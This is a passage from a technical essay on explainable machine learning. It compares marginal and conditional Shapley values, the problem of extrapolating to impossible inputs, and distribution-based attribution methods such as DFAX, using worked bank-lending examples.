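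Extrapolation affected other models on the same data less. Borgonovo and colleagues report that its overall impact was low for a neural network and a random forest, although ordinary permutation still put the network's importance for one feature, access to highways, about 300% above the value from one of their restricted versions. Both models predicted held-out prices less accurately than the regression did, so accuracy on real data did not predict which model would extrapolate badly. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a more direct check, a statistical test for permutation scores that extrapolation has made unreliable, and reports that it detects them dependably in simulations and applications. If damage varies this much between models, that is a stronger reason to check each one than to ban hybrid inputs in general.

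### One impossible input

A very small example shows how an impossible input can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose that only two cases occur, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, equally often, and the model is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 10(1-x_1)x_2.$$

The model returns 0 for the first case and 1 for the second. For the impossible inputs, it returns 1 at $(1,0)$ and 10 at $(0,1)$. The case to explain is $(1,1)$.

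| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 5.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

When only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the marginal rule takes $x_1$ from a random case. Half the time this produces $(0,1)$, so the value is the average of 10 and 1. The conditional rule uses only cases with $x_2 = 1$, all of which are $(1,1)$. The marginal Shapley values are therefore

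$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-5.5) = -2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(5.5-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 2.5,$$

while both conditional values are $\tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25$.

Every real case with $x_1 = 1$ has a higher prediction than every real case with $x_1 = 0$, yet the marginal scores give $x_1 = 1$ a large negative contribution in this case. The negative sign comes entirely from the model's output at $(0,1)$, an input that will never occur.

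Training could have left any number there. If the output at $(0,1)$ is $c$ and the other three outputs stay the same, the marginal values are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{2-c}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{c}{4}.$$

With $c = 0$ the scores are $(0.5, 0)$, with $c = 1$ they are $(0.25, 0.25)$, and with $c = 2$ they are $(0, 0.5)$. All these models are equally accurate on the real cases, so which feature gets the credit depends on a choice of $c$ that no data could have informed.

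### Experiments where the cause is known

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, regard this as the clearest reason to avoid marginal values, which evaluate the model "outside its domain of validity". In their example, pixels from other images fill the gaps in an image of a handwritten digit, and the result no longer looks like a digit. They also tested experimentally whether marginal values produce wrong explanations.

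In their main test, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each, 1% of them outliers. Each point had a hidden switch set to 0 or 1. All 20 features of an ordinary point were noisy readings of the switch, but the first five features of an outlier were readings of the opposite value, so a typical outlier had five features near 1 and fifteen near 0. An isolation forest, a standard method for detecting outliers, classified every point correctly. They then explained its output for the outliers and counted an explanation as correct only if the first five features had the five highest scores.

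A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with hardly any noise, rising to two thirds with the most noise (a standard deviation of 0.15). Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate at every noise level, but the experimenters knew the exact distribution and could sample from it, an advantage these explanations wouldn't have with real data.

The marginal rule goes wrong because it creates new outliers. Suppose an outlier has five features near 1 and fifteen near 0, and only a few of the fifteen are known. The rule fills in the rest from a random point, and about half the time that point has all its features near 1. The result mixes zeros and ones, so the forest scores it as an outlier even though the known features were ordinary. Those features then get some of the credit that belongs to the first five. The conditional rule fills in zeros to match the known features, so the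 forest's output stays normal until features from both groups are known.

This is good evidence that the marginal rule can answer the wrong question, but weaker evidence about extrapolation. Frye and colleagues blame uncontrolled behaviour away from the data, yet the forest seems to behave sensibly here, since a point that mixes zeros and ones is unusual and an outlier detector is supposed to flag it. The criterion is also severe, because there are 15,504 possible sets of five among 20 features, and a single wrong feature in the top five makes the whole explanation count as an error. The correct answer, that the first five features break a pattern in the data, is a fact about the distribution, so it suits the conditional rule much as the linear experiments of Janzing and colleagues suited the marginal one.

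Their other test concerned scores for a model as a whole. For each case, they took the Shapley values for the probability the model gave to the correct answer, then averaged these over the data. Each feature's average should be the part of the model's accuracy that the feature accounts for, so a negative average would mean the feature makes the model less accurate.

They first built an artificial example with three variables, which they suggest reading as disease severity, treatment intensity and death. Severe cases get more intensive treatment and more often die, but at any given severity, intensive treatment slightly lowers the risk. A decision tree learned these risks exactly, yet its marginal score for treatment was negative. When only the treatment is known, the marginal rule draws the severity from all patients, so intensive treatment lowers the predicted risk. This makes the prediction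 worse for most of the patients who died, because they had been treated intensively. The conditional rule draws the severity from patients with the same treatment, and its score was positive.

The unusual combinations in this example do occur, and the tree's predictions for them are correct. The marginal rule's only error is giving them too much weight, so an analyst who removed every impossible input would still get the negative score. Defenders of the narrow scope must therefore require inputs to be as common in the explanation as they are in reality, not just possible.

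The same thing happened on real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, was older or younger than the median age. The data include four weights and three lengths, which are closely correlated because bigger abalones are both heavier and longer. One feature got a large negative marginal score, while the conditional scores looked very different. Taken at face value, the negative score means that the network would predict better without this feature, but the method gives no grounds for believing that. This is a good reason to prefer the conditional scores for finding out how the network's accuracy divides among the measurements.

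### Where the model is qualified

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* that a neural network's input space is too large to go through, so a model generally need only be responsible for in-distribution samples. They object to integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the case being explained. For example, with a baseline of zeros and the case $[6,8,6,10]$, the halfway point is $[3,4,3,5]$, which they consider virtually impossible for the model to encounter.

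The premise is plausible, but their way of applying it is not. They count an intermediate input as off-distribution if the model's decision there differs from its decision on the explained case. By that definition, every approved applicant is off-distribution when the bank explains a rejection. Their method stays inside a small box around the case, so it can miss larger changes that alter the prediction. Suppose a model returns 0 below some threshold and 1 above it, and no real case lies near the threshold. Small changes to real cases then never alter a prediction, and Hooker and colleagues point out that local methods would find hardly any sensitivity in the model, despite its wide range of predictions.

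Freiesleben and König (2023) make a more careful case in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, which lists misconceptions in research on explainable AI. Misconception 8, "Extrapolating to Stay True to the Model", is the view that an explanation which relies on extrapolation is true to the model, while one confined to the data manifold is true only to the data. They accept that nearly every method queries the model somehow, but they object to querying it in regions without training data, which they compare to asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology. Their reason is that models fitted to the same data, with similarly high test performance, give different predictions in those regions.

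They don't reject such queries altogether. The model is defined outside the data manifold, so we can learn more about it from its outputs there, and this can help with debugging or robustness checks. But they believe that for most purposes people are interested in the model's behaviour in "areas where it is (at least putatively) qualified". They add that an explanation's interpretation becomes very unclear once it leaves the manifold.

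"Putatively" means that the qualified population can include people for whom the model works badly. A bank may wrongly claim that its model works for young applicants, but they still belong to the qualified population, and an explanation of the model should cover them. So the boundary of this population depends on what people rely on the model for. Freiesleben and König don't say how to draw it, and their "most" is a judgement that they don't support for each purpose.

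### Unreliable outputs are still outputs

An advocate of the wide scope can accept all of this and still disagree. The model in the two-case example always returns 10 at $(0,1)$. That output is arbitrary only in the sense that the data didn't determine it, and it is as much a part of the formula as the output at $(1,1)$. The same is true of the outputs of the 100 neural networks that disagreed with each other away from the data. Their disagreement is a serious problem for a scientist who hopes to learn about the world from one of them. But a bank uses a single network, and that network's output for a given input is certain. An explanation that includes such outputs can therefore describe the model accurately even if it is a poor guide to the world.

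The extrapolation argument shows that some outputs are untrustworthy as predictions, but it needs a further premise to show that an explanation should leave them out. Freiesleben and König supply one by saying what explanations are usually for. If the rejected applicant wants to understand how the bank treats people like her, the model's output for a 22-year-old with thirty years of work is irrelevant, even if it happens to be sensible. But a fraud investigator who wants to know what a forged application could get past the model may need exactly that output, however absurd it is. In both cases, the output's relevance depends on the purpose of the explanation and hardly at all on the quality of the extrapolation.

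A more modest version of the argument supports reporting the contributions of real and strange inputs separately, whatever the explanation is for, but doesn't justify ignoring the strange ones. A marginal score adds outputs from inside and outside the qualified population into one number without recording the proportions. In the two-case example, $x_1$ would have scored 0.25 if the output at $(0,1)$ had been 1. The actual output is 9 higher, which lowers the score by 2.25 to −2. From −2 alone, a user who cares about real cases can't recover the 0.25, and one who cares about strange inputs can't tell that $(0,1)$ is the one to look at.

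Keeping to realistic inputs also leaves some questions about a model unanswerable. Suppose an analyst computes permutation importance for the two-case model but shuffles $x_1$ only among cases with the same $x_2$. Nothing changes, so $x_1$ scores zero, and by the same reasoning so does $x_2$. Yet without either feature the model could only guess. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticizes conditional permutation because it can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features. Conditional Shapley values avoid the double zero by giving each feature 0.25, but they would give the same scores if the formula were $f = x_1$.

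Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the effect and suggest removing or shuffling correlated features in pairs, then retraining. This would show that the two features matter together, but not which of them the existing formula uses, because they never vary separately in the real cases. To find that out, an analyst has to run the model on an input such as $(0,1)$ or read the formula.

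## Should two models that agree on all real data get the same explanation?

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, once as she declares it on the form ($x_1$) and once as it appears in her tax records ($x_2$). Both figures are on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. In all the bank's data the two figures are equal. The bank is choosing between three models:

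$$f_A = x_1, \qquad f_B = x_2, \qquad f_C = 3x_1 - 2x_2.$$

For anyone whose two figures match, all three models return that figure, since $3x - 2x = x$. No test on real applicants can distinguish the models. Advocates of the wide scope still want three different explanations because the formulas differ, while advocates of the narrow scope want only one because every applicant would get the same result from any of them.

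Each model predicts 1 for an applicant at $(1,1)$ and 0 on average, so there is again a difference of 1 to divide.

| Model | Marginal $v$, only $x_1$ known | Marginal $v$, only $x_2$ known | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_A$ | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| $f_B$ | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| $f_C$ | 3 | −2 | (3, −2) | (½, ½) |

To get the marginal scores for $f_C$, start from $x_1 = 1$ alone. The rule draws $x_2$ from the whole population, where its mean is 0, so the value is 3. From $x_2 = 1$ alone, the value is −2. The scores are therefore

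$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(3-0) + \tfrac12\bigl(1-(-2)\bigr) = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(-2-0) + \tfrac12(1-3) = -2.$$

Under the conditional rule, either figure determines the other, so the value is 1 for every model and each feature gets $\tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12$.

### Why the rules part here

The conditional result also holds for nonlinear models. If two models return the same output on every real input, the conditional rule gives them the same $v(S)$ for every set $S$, and so the same scores.

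Frye and colleagues point out that many models can match in this way. Whenever the features obey an exact relation, adding a multiple of that relation to the formula leaves every real prediction unchanged. In the bank's data the relation is $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, and $f_C$ is $f_A$ plus twice the left-hand side.

The marginal rule also runs the models on inputs such as $(1,0)$, where they return 1, 0 and 3. Any rule that satisfies the Dummy axiom, marginal or not, has to explain $f_A$ and $f_B$ differently. The axiom gives $x_2$ a score of zero in $f_A$ and $x_1$ a score of zero in $f_B$, and since the scores must add up to 1, they must be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. So no rule whose scores add up in this way can satisfy the Dummy axiom and also give the same explanation to models that agree on all real data.

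Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) named these two standards in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. A method has *weak implementation invariance* if it gives equal scores to any two models that agree on every possible input, and *strong implementation invariance* if the models only have to agree on the data. Marginal Shapley values have only the weak kind, while conditional Shapley values have both. Lin and colleagues call the strong version "perhaps reasonable", and that hedge seems right because the strong version rules out the Dummy axiom.

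Frye and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that marginal values give different explanations for any two such models. In the earlier example where only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ occur, the marginal scores depend on the outputs at the impossible inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ only through their difference. Adding a million to both of those outputs would therefore leave the marginal scores of both real cases unchanged. Models with different marginal scores must differ somewhere, but models with equal scores can differ too.

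### Models that nearly agree

Real models rarely match exactly, so it matters what happens when they almost do. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, proved that conditional Shapley values can't drift further apart than the predictions. For models $f$ and $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i \bigl(\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr],$$

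where both averages are over the data distribution. Marginal values have no such guarantee when features are strongly dependent.

In one of their examples, two features are noisy copies of the same quantity, and a third is independent of both. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions of the models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $2x_1 + x_3$ typically differ by about 0.14. The marginal score of $x_2$ is $x_2$ itself in the first model, typically about 1 in size, and exactly zero in the second. The conditional scores hardly change between the two models.

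In another of their examples, the model multiplies the difference between two nearly identical features by a large number. With $f = 10(x_1 - x_2)$ and noise of 0.01, the predictions stay close to 0, usually within 0.3. Yet a case with both features near 1 gets marginal scores of about +10 and −10. The same kind of cancellation gave house 63 a property-tax score of 448.

Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at a US credit-card company, were concerned partly because lenders retrain models periodically. If a routine update changes the reasons in an applicant's rejection notice but not the rejection itself, she may fairly wonder whether the first reasons meant anything. The bank could answer, with equal justification, that it now uses a different formula and the notice describes it correctly.

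However, conditional scores don't make feature *rankings* stable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that retraining with a different random seed could reverse the order of correlated features in 68% of 77 public datasets, and that switching to conditional scores doesn't solve this when the features have equal causal effects. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, so the 68% needs confirmation. But the claim about conditional scores fits the income example, where the two scores are tied at ½ and any tiny difference between two trained models decides which feature ranks first, even if the scores barely change.

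Strong invariance also has a price. Lin and colleagues derived limits on how much the scores can change when the *applicant's* values change slightly. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and never exceeds $B$ in size, the limit for marginal Shapley values is proportional to $L$, and for conditional ones to

$$L + 2BM.$$

$M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the unknown features shifts with the known ones. It is 0 for independent features. For two standardised normal features, the formula gives about 1 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 5 at 0.99. So when features are nearly copies of each other, two almost identical applicants could in principle get quite different conditional scores. These are worst-case limits, which Lin and colleagues call conservative, and they don't show that such jumps are common.

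### An audit of the census model

Frye and colleagues tested a case where two models almost always agree and one of the input features is sensitive. They trained a neural network on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census, using 13 features to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The network was right 85% of the time, compared with 76% for always guessing the more common answer. They then produced an altered version that was equally accurate and made the same prediction as the original in over 98.5% of cases.

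For each version, they computed scores for the whole model. The marginal score for sex fell to zero in the altered model, while the conditional score barely changed. Relying on marginal scores alone can therefore mislead an audit.

Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a failure because the two models behave almost identically and so have the same gender bias. As in the earlier audit example, the zero may still describe the formula correctly. The conditional score doesn't show that the formula has changed, so an auditor who had ordered a bank to stop using sex as an input couldn't use it to confirm that the bank had complied.

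Despite the 98.5% agreement, the altered model might treat women noticeably differently from the original if most of the changed predictions concerned them. An auditor should compare the predictions group by group before calling the two models equally biased.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) proves a related result for scores that measure how much each feature contributes to a model's bias between groups, rather than to a single prediction. Scores based on conditional values stay close whenever two models' predictions are close on the data, but the guarantee for marginal values requires the predictions to be close on hybrid inputs too.

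### Is it still an explanation of the model?

If conditional scores can't distinguish $f_A$ from $f_B$, a critic may ask whether they describe a model at all, or only the data. Frye and colleagues supply the critic with a striking result. Suppose the model is ideal, so that its predicted probability of an outcome $y$ equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$. The conditional value function then becomes

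$$v(S) = \int p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\; dx_{\bar S} = p(y \mid x_S).$$

The right-hand side is the true probability of the outcome among people with the known features, so it doesn't depend on the model. Miroshnikov and colleagues have a similar result for numerical predictions. If the outcome is $f(X)$ plus independent noise, the model's conditional scores are identical to the outcome's.

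Frye and colleagues checked their result on survey data about drug use. A random forest predicted whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had ever taken ecstasy or mushrooms, and was right in 82% of cases. Because there were only ten such features, they could estimate the conditional distributions directly by matching people in the data, so a poor estimate is unlikely to have distorted the scores.

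They then trained a separate forest on each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible subsets of the ten features. They used each forest's accuracy as the value of its subset and computed a new set of Shapley values. A feature's score was therefore the average gain in accuracy from adding it and retraining. These scores agreed with the original forest's conditional scores but not with its marginal scores. Path-dependent TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal scores, which is further evidence against classifying it as conditional.

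The experiment is good evidence that conditional scores can identify the features that are informative about LSD use. Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage of those scores. But the same answer came from 1,024 separately trained forests, nearly all of which lacked some of the original forest's inputs. That is a little disconcerting for someone who wanted to know about the original forest.

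An analyst can sometimes explain a model without access to it. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a method that estimates Shapley-style scores from a table of cases and predictions. The paper calls these explanations "true to the data" by necessity, because the method cannot determine what the model would return for an input outside the table.

The criticism is fair for an ideal model but overstated in general, because conditional scores depend on the model's predictions for real cases, and those predictions can be wrong. If the bank doubled every output of $f_A$, both conditional scores at $(1,1)$ would double to 1. A model that returned the same number for everyone would get conditional scores of zero, however informative the features were, whereas the retraining procedure would still give the features credit. The scores therefore describe the model's predictions across a population, but not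 how its formula produces them. The more accurate the model, the closer its predictions are to the facts about that population, and the less information the scores contain that is specific to the model.

The scores can also change while the model stays the same. If declared income and taxed income became unrelated, the conditional scores of $f_A$ at $(1,1)$ would move from (½, ½) to $(1,0)$. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) objects to conditional values because, although they are robust to changes in the model away from the data, they are highly sensitive to changes in the feature distribution.

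### Realistic, but about nothing

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) shows that an explanation of an image classifier can fit the data without describing the model. It studies attributions based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. For any real image, some small changes produce another realistic image, such as a handwritten digit with a slightly thicker stroke, while most others just add specks. The directions of the realistic changes make up the *tangent space* of the data manifold.

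Bordt and colleagues propose that an attribution is more explanatory the more of it lies in the tangent space. In one test, they split attributions for digits into a part inside the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. Participants found the inside part more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the other part. But they didn't know the pictures were related to explanations, so their answers show which pictures look orderly and are little evidence of which ones describe the classifier correctly.

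Bordt and colleagues recognize the limitation. An algorithm could pick a random direction in the tangent space and present it as the attribution, which would look structured but be unrelated to the model. One standard check is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the attribution changes. The random attribution would fail this check because it never used the weights. They conclude that an attribution has to be related to both the data and the model.

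This is a good objection to judging explanations by realism alone, but it is weaker against conditional Shapley values, which use the model's outputs. Lin and colleagues ran the randomisation check on a network that predicts wine quality. Methods that remove features, which include Shapley values, passed the check, and their attributions lost their resemblance to the originals faster than those of two gradient-based methods.

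Bordt and colleagues also proved that a neural network can classify every test case correctly even though, for nearly half of them, its gradient is at right angles to the tangent space. For those cases, the output responds to small changes only in directions that no realistic change takes. They show that ordinary training can produce such a network. This bears on the bank's three models because it means that accurate models can behave quite differently just off the data without anyone having deliberately altered them.

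### Trouble for both value functions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22". They first object that the conditional one requires estimating $2^d$ distributions for $d$ features, which is over a billion for 30 features. The model being explained may contain none of the information needed to estimate them.

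Their second objection is more damaging because it affects the property that makes conditional scores appealing. Suppose a model approves an applicant only if she has both a stable job and savings. The two are independent, and half the population has each. The model's prediction is 1 for an approved applicant and ¼ on average. Now suppose the database lists savings twice, in dollars and in euros, and the analyst can include the second column or leave it out.

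| Features included | Job | Savings (dollars) | Savings (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| Three | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Job and savings are equally important when there are two features, but with three, job scores well above either savings column, and the two savings scores add up to only 0.333. Job's score rises because a random order of three features is more likely to put some version of savings before it, and having a job adds more to the prediction once savings are known.

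Nothing about the applicant or her prediction has changed. So the conditional rule gives matching models the same explanation only if the analyst uses the same list of features for both. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sensitive feature with a perfect proxy. Two fairness audits of the same function would produce different numbers if only one counted the proxy as a separate feature. Adding a column that the formula ignores doesn't change the other features' marginal scores. If the model uses only the dollar column, the euro column gets zero and the other two scores stay at 0.375.

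Kumar and colleagues raise the extrapolation problem against the marginal rule, using a model with features $x_1$, $x_2$ and a third that an engineer computed as their product. Lenders do much the same when they add the ratio of debt to income as a feature. If an applicant earns 50,000 and owes 10,000, her ratio is 0.2. But when the marginal rule holds only her income and debt fixed, it may fill in a ratio of 0.9 from another applicant. The resulting input contradicts arithmetic, so it is unrealistic in a stronger sense than the 22-year-old with thirty years of work.

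Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general solution to feature importance. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that each value function is meaningful in the right application. The catch-22 does seem to be a problem only for someone who wants one set of scores for every purpose. Still, the duplicate column is awkward even for someone who has chosen the conditional rule for good reasons, because she must also decide what counts as a feature, and she can't determine that from the data.

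### When the relation breaks

If the bank's own software computes the debt-to-income ratio, nobody can submit an application with the wrong ratio. Two models that differ only on such applications will never disagree about a real applicant, and an applicant would probably gain nothing from hearing about the difference. The same is true of savings in dollars and euros if one column is computed from the other.

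Declared and taxed income, by contrast, can differ. Suppose they matched in the bank's data only because its staff compared every form with the tax records and sent mismatches back, and the bank then drops this check. An applicant with an average income can now declare one that is a standard deviation higher, which puts her at $(1,0)$. If she had declared her income honestly, every model would have given her a 0. With $f_B$ she still gets a 0, but with $f_A$ she gets a 1 and with $f_C$ a 3. The choice of model made no difference to past applicants, but it now determines whether lying raises an applicant's score and by how much.

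The marginal scores, 3 for declared income and −2 for taxed income, show that $f_C$ depends on the two remaining equal, which the conditional scores of (½, ½) do not show. Marginal scores are a less dependable warning for more complicated models, because differences can cancel.

The data alone can't show whether software, staff or luck made the bank's figures match. If 10,000 applicants all have matching figures, the true rate of mismatches could still be about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A bank with a million applicants a year might then see 300 mismatches a year. In practice, "all real data" means the data collected so far, and two models that agree on it may disagree about someone who hasn't applied yet.

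The conditional scores do differ between the models once such a person applies, but by then the bank has already scored her application. The value with both features known is the model's actual output for her, so if nearly everyone else's figures still match, the scores at $(1,0)$ are $(1,0)$ for $f_A$, $(½, −½)$ for $f_B$ and $(2,1)$ for $f_C$.

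## Can a formal definition settle the question?

One way to end the dispute would be to define feature attribution so that only one side's methods count. Li and Ting (2025) propose such a definition in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*. They complain that researchers have designed attribution methods for years without formally stating the problem. Under their definition, a score is valid only if the data distribution supports it. They write that understanding a model across its entire input space is a different objective, with "limited practical applications". AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation at its 2026 meeting.

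### What makes a score valid

The definition concerns a classifier $f$, a case $x^*$ with the prediction $y^* = f(x^*)$, and a dataset $X$. Li and Ting assume that $x^*$, $X$ and the training data of $f$ are all independent samples from one distribution $\mathcal{P}$. An attribution gives each feature $s$ a score

$$I(x^*, s \mid X),$$

which measures how much the value $x^*_s$ influenced $f$ to produce $y^*$. Whatever computes the scores must come directly from $X$, and a score is valid if and only if $\mathcal{P}$ supports it.

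The definition assumes that the applicant comes from the same distribution as the people in the bank's data. It therefore doesn't cover a forged application or an applicant whose declared and taxed incomes don't match, although the bank may particularly want an explanation in such cases.

Li and Ting give no formula for "supports". They seem to apply a simpler rule, that a method may use existing rows of the dataset but may not alter them or invent new ones. They reject the usual form of SHAP because its hybrid inputs are not independent samples from $\mathcal{P}$. Taken literally, that reason would also rule out DLIME, a variant of LIME that they accept. DLIME uses a cluster of real cases selected for their resemblance to the explained case $x^*$, so they are not independent samples from $\mathcal{P}$ either.

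Conditional Shapley values are harder to classify, and Li and Ting's analysis of SHAP doesn't discuss them. An analyst who estimates them from matching real records, as Sundararajan and Najmi did, alters no rows, so her scores should meet the definition. If she trains a generator to produce plausible completions, her inputs may all be realistic even though none is a row of $X$.

### Which methods pass

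| Method | What it computes scores from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | random variations on the case | fails |
| LINEX, in the version tested | random variations on the case | fails |
| SHAP, in its usual form | hybrid inputs | fails |
| DLIME | a cluster of real cases near the explained one | passes |
| MAPLE and SLISE | real cases near the explained one | passes |
| Shapley values with retraining | a new model for each set of features | passes |

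The last row uses the ordinary Shapley formula with a different value function. To find $v(S)$, an analyst deletes every column outside $S$, trains a new classifier on the remaining columns and takes its prediction for $x^*$, so none of the inputs contain made-up values. But 16 features require 65,536 classifiers, and Li and Ting accept that this is infeasible in practice.

This method explains many classifiers at once, but the bank uses only one of them. The bank's model $f_A = x_1$ copies declared income and ignores taxed income. A new model trained on taxed income alone would copy taxed income, because the two figures are always equal in the data. The value at $(1,1)$ with only $x_2$ known is therefore 1, and the scores are (½, ½). Taxed income gets half the credit even though $f_A$ doesn't use it, because the new model would. The forests that Frye and colleagues retrained on the drug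 survey had the same limitation.

The definition also provides no way to choose between methods that satisfy it. Two such methods can give the same case conflicting scores, and both sets of scores are valid.

### Densities instead of queries

Li and Ting's own method is called DFAX, for Distributional Feature Attribution eXplanations. It asks how typical the case's feature value is of its predicted class, compared with everyone else:

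$$I(x^*, s \mid X) = K^s(x^* \mid X_{y^*}) - K^s(x^* \mid X \setminus X_{y^*}).$$

$X_{y^*}$ contains the cases that the model puts in the same class as $x^*$, and $K^s$ estimates the density of feature $s$ at the value $x^*_s$. In the main version of DFAX, the estimate is an average of closeness scores,

$$K^s(x^* \mid X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} e^{-\gamma (x^*_s - x_s)^2}.$$

A case with the same value contributes 1, and a distant one contributes almost 0. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance.

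Suppose the bank approves anyone whose declared income is above average, and its dataset contains four past applicants. All figures are on a standardised scale.

| Past applicant | Declared income | Taxed income | Years at address | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | approved |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | approved |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | rejected |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 | rejected |

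A new applicant has the value 1 for all three features, and the model approves her. Let $\gamma = \tfrac12$. Her declared income is 0.5 away from that of each approved applicant, so the density among them is $e^{-0.125} \approx 0.88$. The rejected applicants' declared incomes are 1.5 and 2.5 away from hers, so the density among them is $\tfrac12(e^{-1.125} + e^{-3.125}) \approx 0.18$. The score for declared income is the difference, 0.70. For years at address, both groups have the same density of about 0.57, so the score is 0.

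Taxed income also scores 0.70, because its column is identical to the column for declared income. The bank's formula doesn't use taxed income, but the scores can't reflect this because DFAX uses only the predicted class of each case and never runs the model on new inputs. The scores would be the same if the bank approved people by taxed income, or by $3x_1 - 2x_2$. They would also be the same if the model were barely confident in its decisions instead of certain, though this would change conditional Shapley values computed from its probabilities.

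Li and Ting present this independence as an advantage, because DFAX works when a classifier is confidential or expensive to run. They add that an analyst can replace the predictions with the true labels to explain the classes in the data without a classifier. But if a classifier is right 99% of the time, the explanation of its predictions will usually be close to the one produced from the true labels. Freiesleben and König distinguish the actual reasons for a decision from good reasons for it. To illustrate confusing the two, they describe an explainer that has access to only a single prediction from the model. DFAX is a milder case because it uses the predictions for a whole dataset. Still, it can only show that this applicant's income is typical of people the bank approves, which may not be why the bank approved her.

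DFAX can also miss features that the model does use, because it considers each one separately. Suppose a bank approves people who have either a mortgage or a car loan but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. An applicant with only a mortgage is approved. Half of all approved applicants have a mortgage, and so do half of the rejected ones, so the mortgage scores 0. Having no car loan scores 0 for the same reason. Yet the two features together determine the decision. Marginal and conditional Shapley values would both give each feature ¼. Every input in this example is realistic, so keeping to the data distribution evidently doesn't guarantee that a score measures a feature's influence on the classifier.

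### Ten datasets

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of tables, text and images, with 100 test cases from each, using two common measures, the *deletion score* and the *insertion score*. For the deletion score, a program replaces the case's features with random noise, starting with the feature the explanation ranks highest. It records the model's probability for the original class at each step and takes the area under the resulting curve. If the explanation is good, the probability falls quickly, so a low score is better. For the insertion score, the program starts from noise and restores the real values in the same order, so a high score is better. The averages over the ten datasets were as follows.

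| Method | Passes the definition | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFAX | yes | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME | yes | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| LINEX | no | 0.529 | 0.633 |
| SLISE | yes | 0.546 | 0.607 |
| Random order | – | 0.571 | 0.584 |
| MAPLE | yes | 0.567 | 0.580 |
| SHAP | no | 0.525 | 0.546 |

DFAX does best by a wide margin, and one of its two versions ranked first or second on nearly every dataset. Li and Ting attribute this partly to DFAX staying within the data distribution and partly to it using the whole dataset. The table gives little support to the first explanation. MAPLE meets the definition but does worse than a random order on insertion. LINEX, which doesn't meet the definition, beats both MAPLE and SLISE on both measures, and SHAP also beats MAPLE and SLISE on deletion.

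SHAP's strikingly low insertion score, below that of a random order, is odd in at least one case. On a rice dataset with seven features, SHAP scored 0.726 and a random order 0.739. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted feature values to get the log-odds of a class. The features are standardised and the noise averages zero, so restoring feature $i$ changes the expected log-odds by $\beta_i x_i$, which is also the feature's marginal Shapley value for the log-odds. Restoring features from the highest Shapley value to the lowest therefore keeps the expected log-odds as high as possible at every step. The insertion score averages probabilities, which need not follow the log-odds exactly, but SHAP should still beat a random order comfortably. The settings or the ranking used for SHAP seem a likelier explanation for its low score than hybrid inputs.

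The tuning also favoured DFAX somewhat. Li and Ting chose each method's settings by its deletion and insertion scores on separate validation cases. For DFAX, they tried nine values of $\gamma$, from 0.0001 to 10,000. At the highest value, which they used for one dataset, feature values more than about 0.03 standard deviations apart get practically no weight. For SHAP, they tuned only how to select 100 background rows, and DLIME had no settings to tune on the four two-class datasets. However, they also searched a wide range of settings for LINEX and SLISE, and both still did much worse than DFAX.

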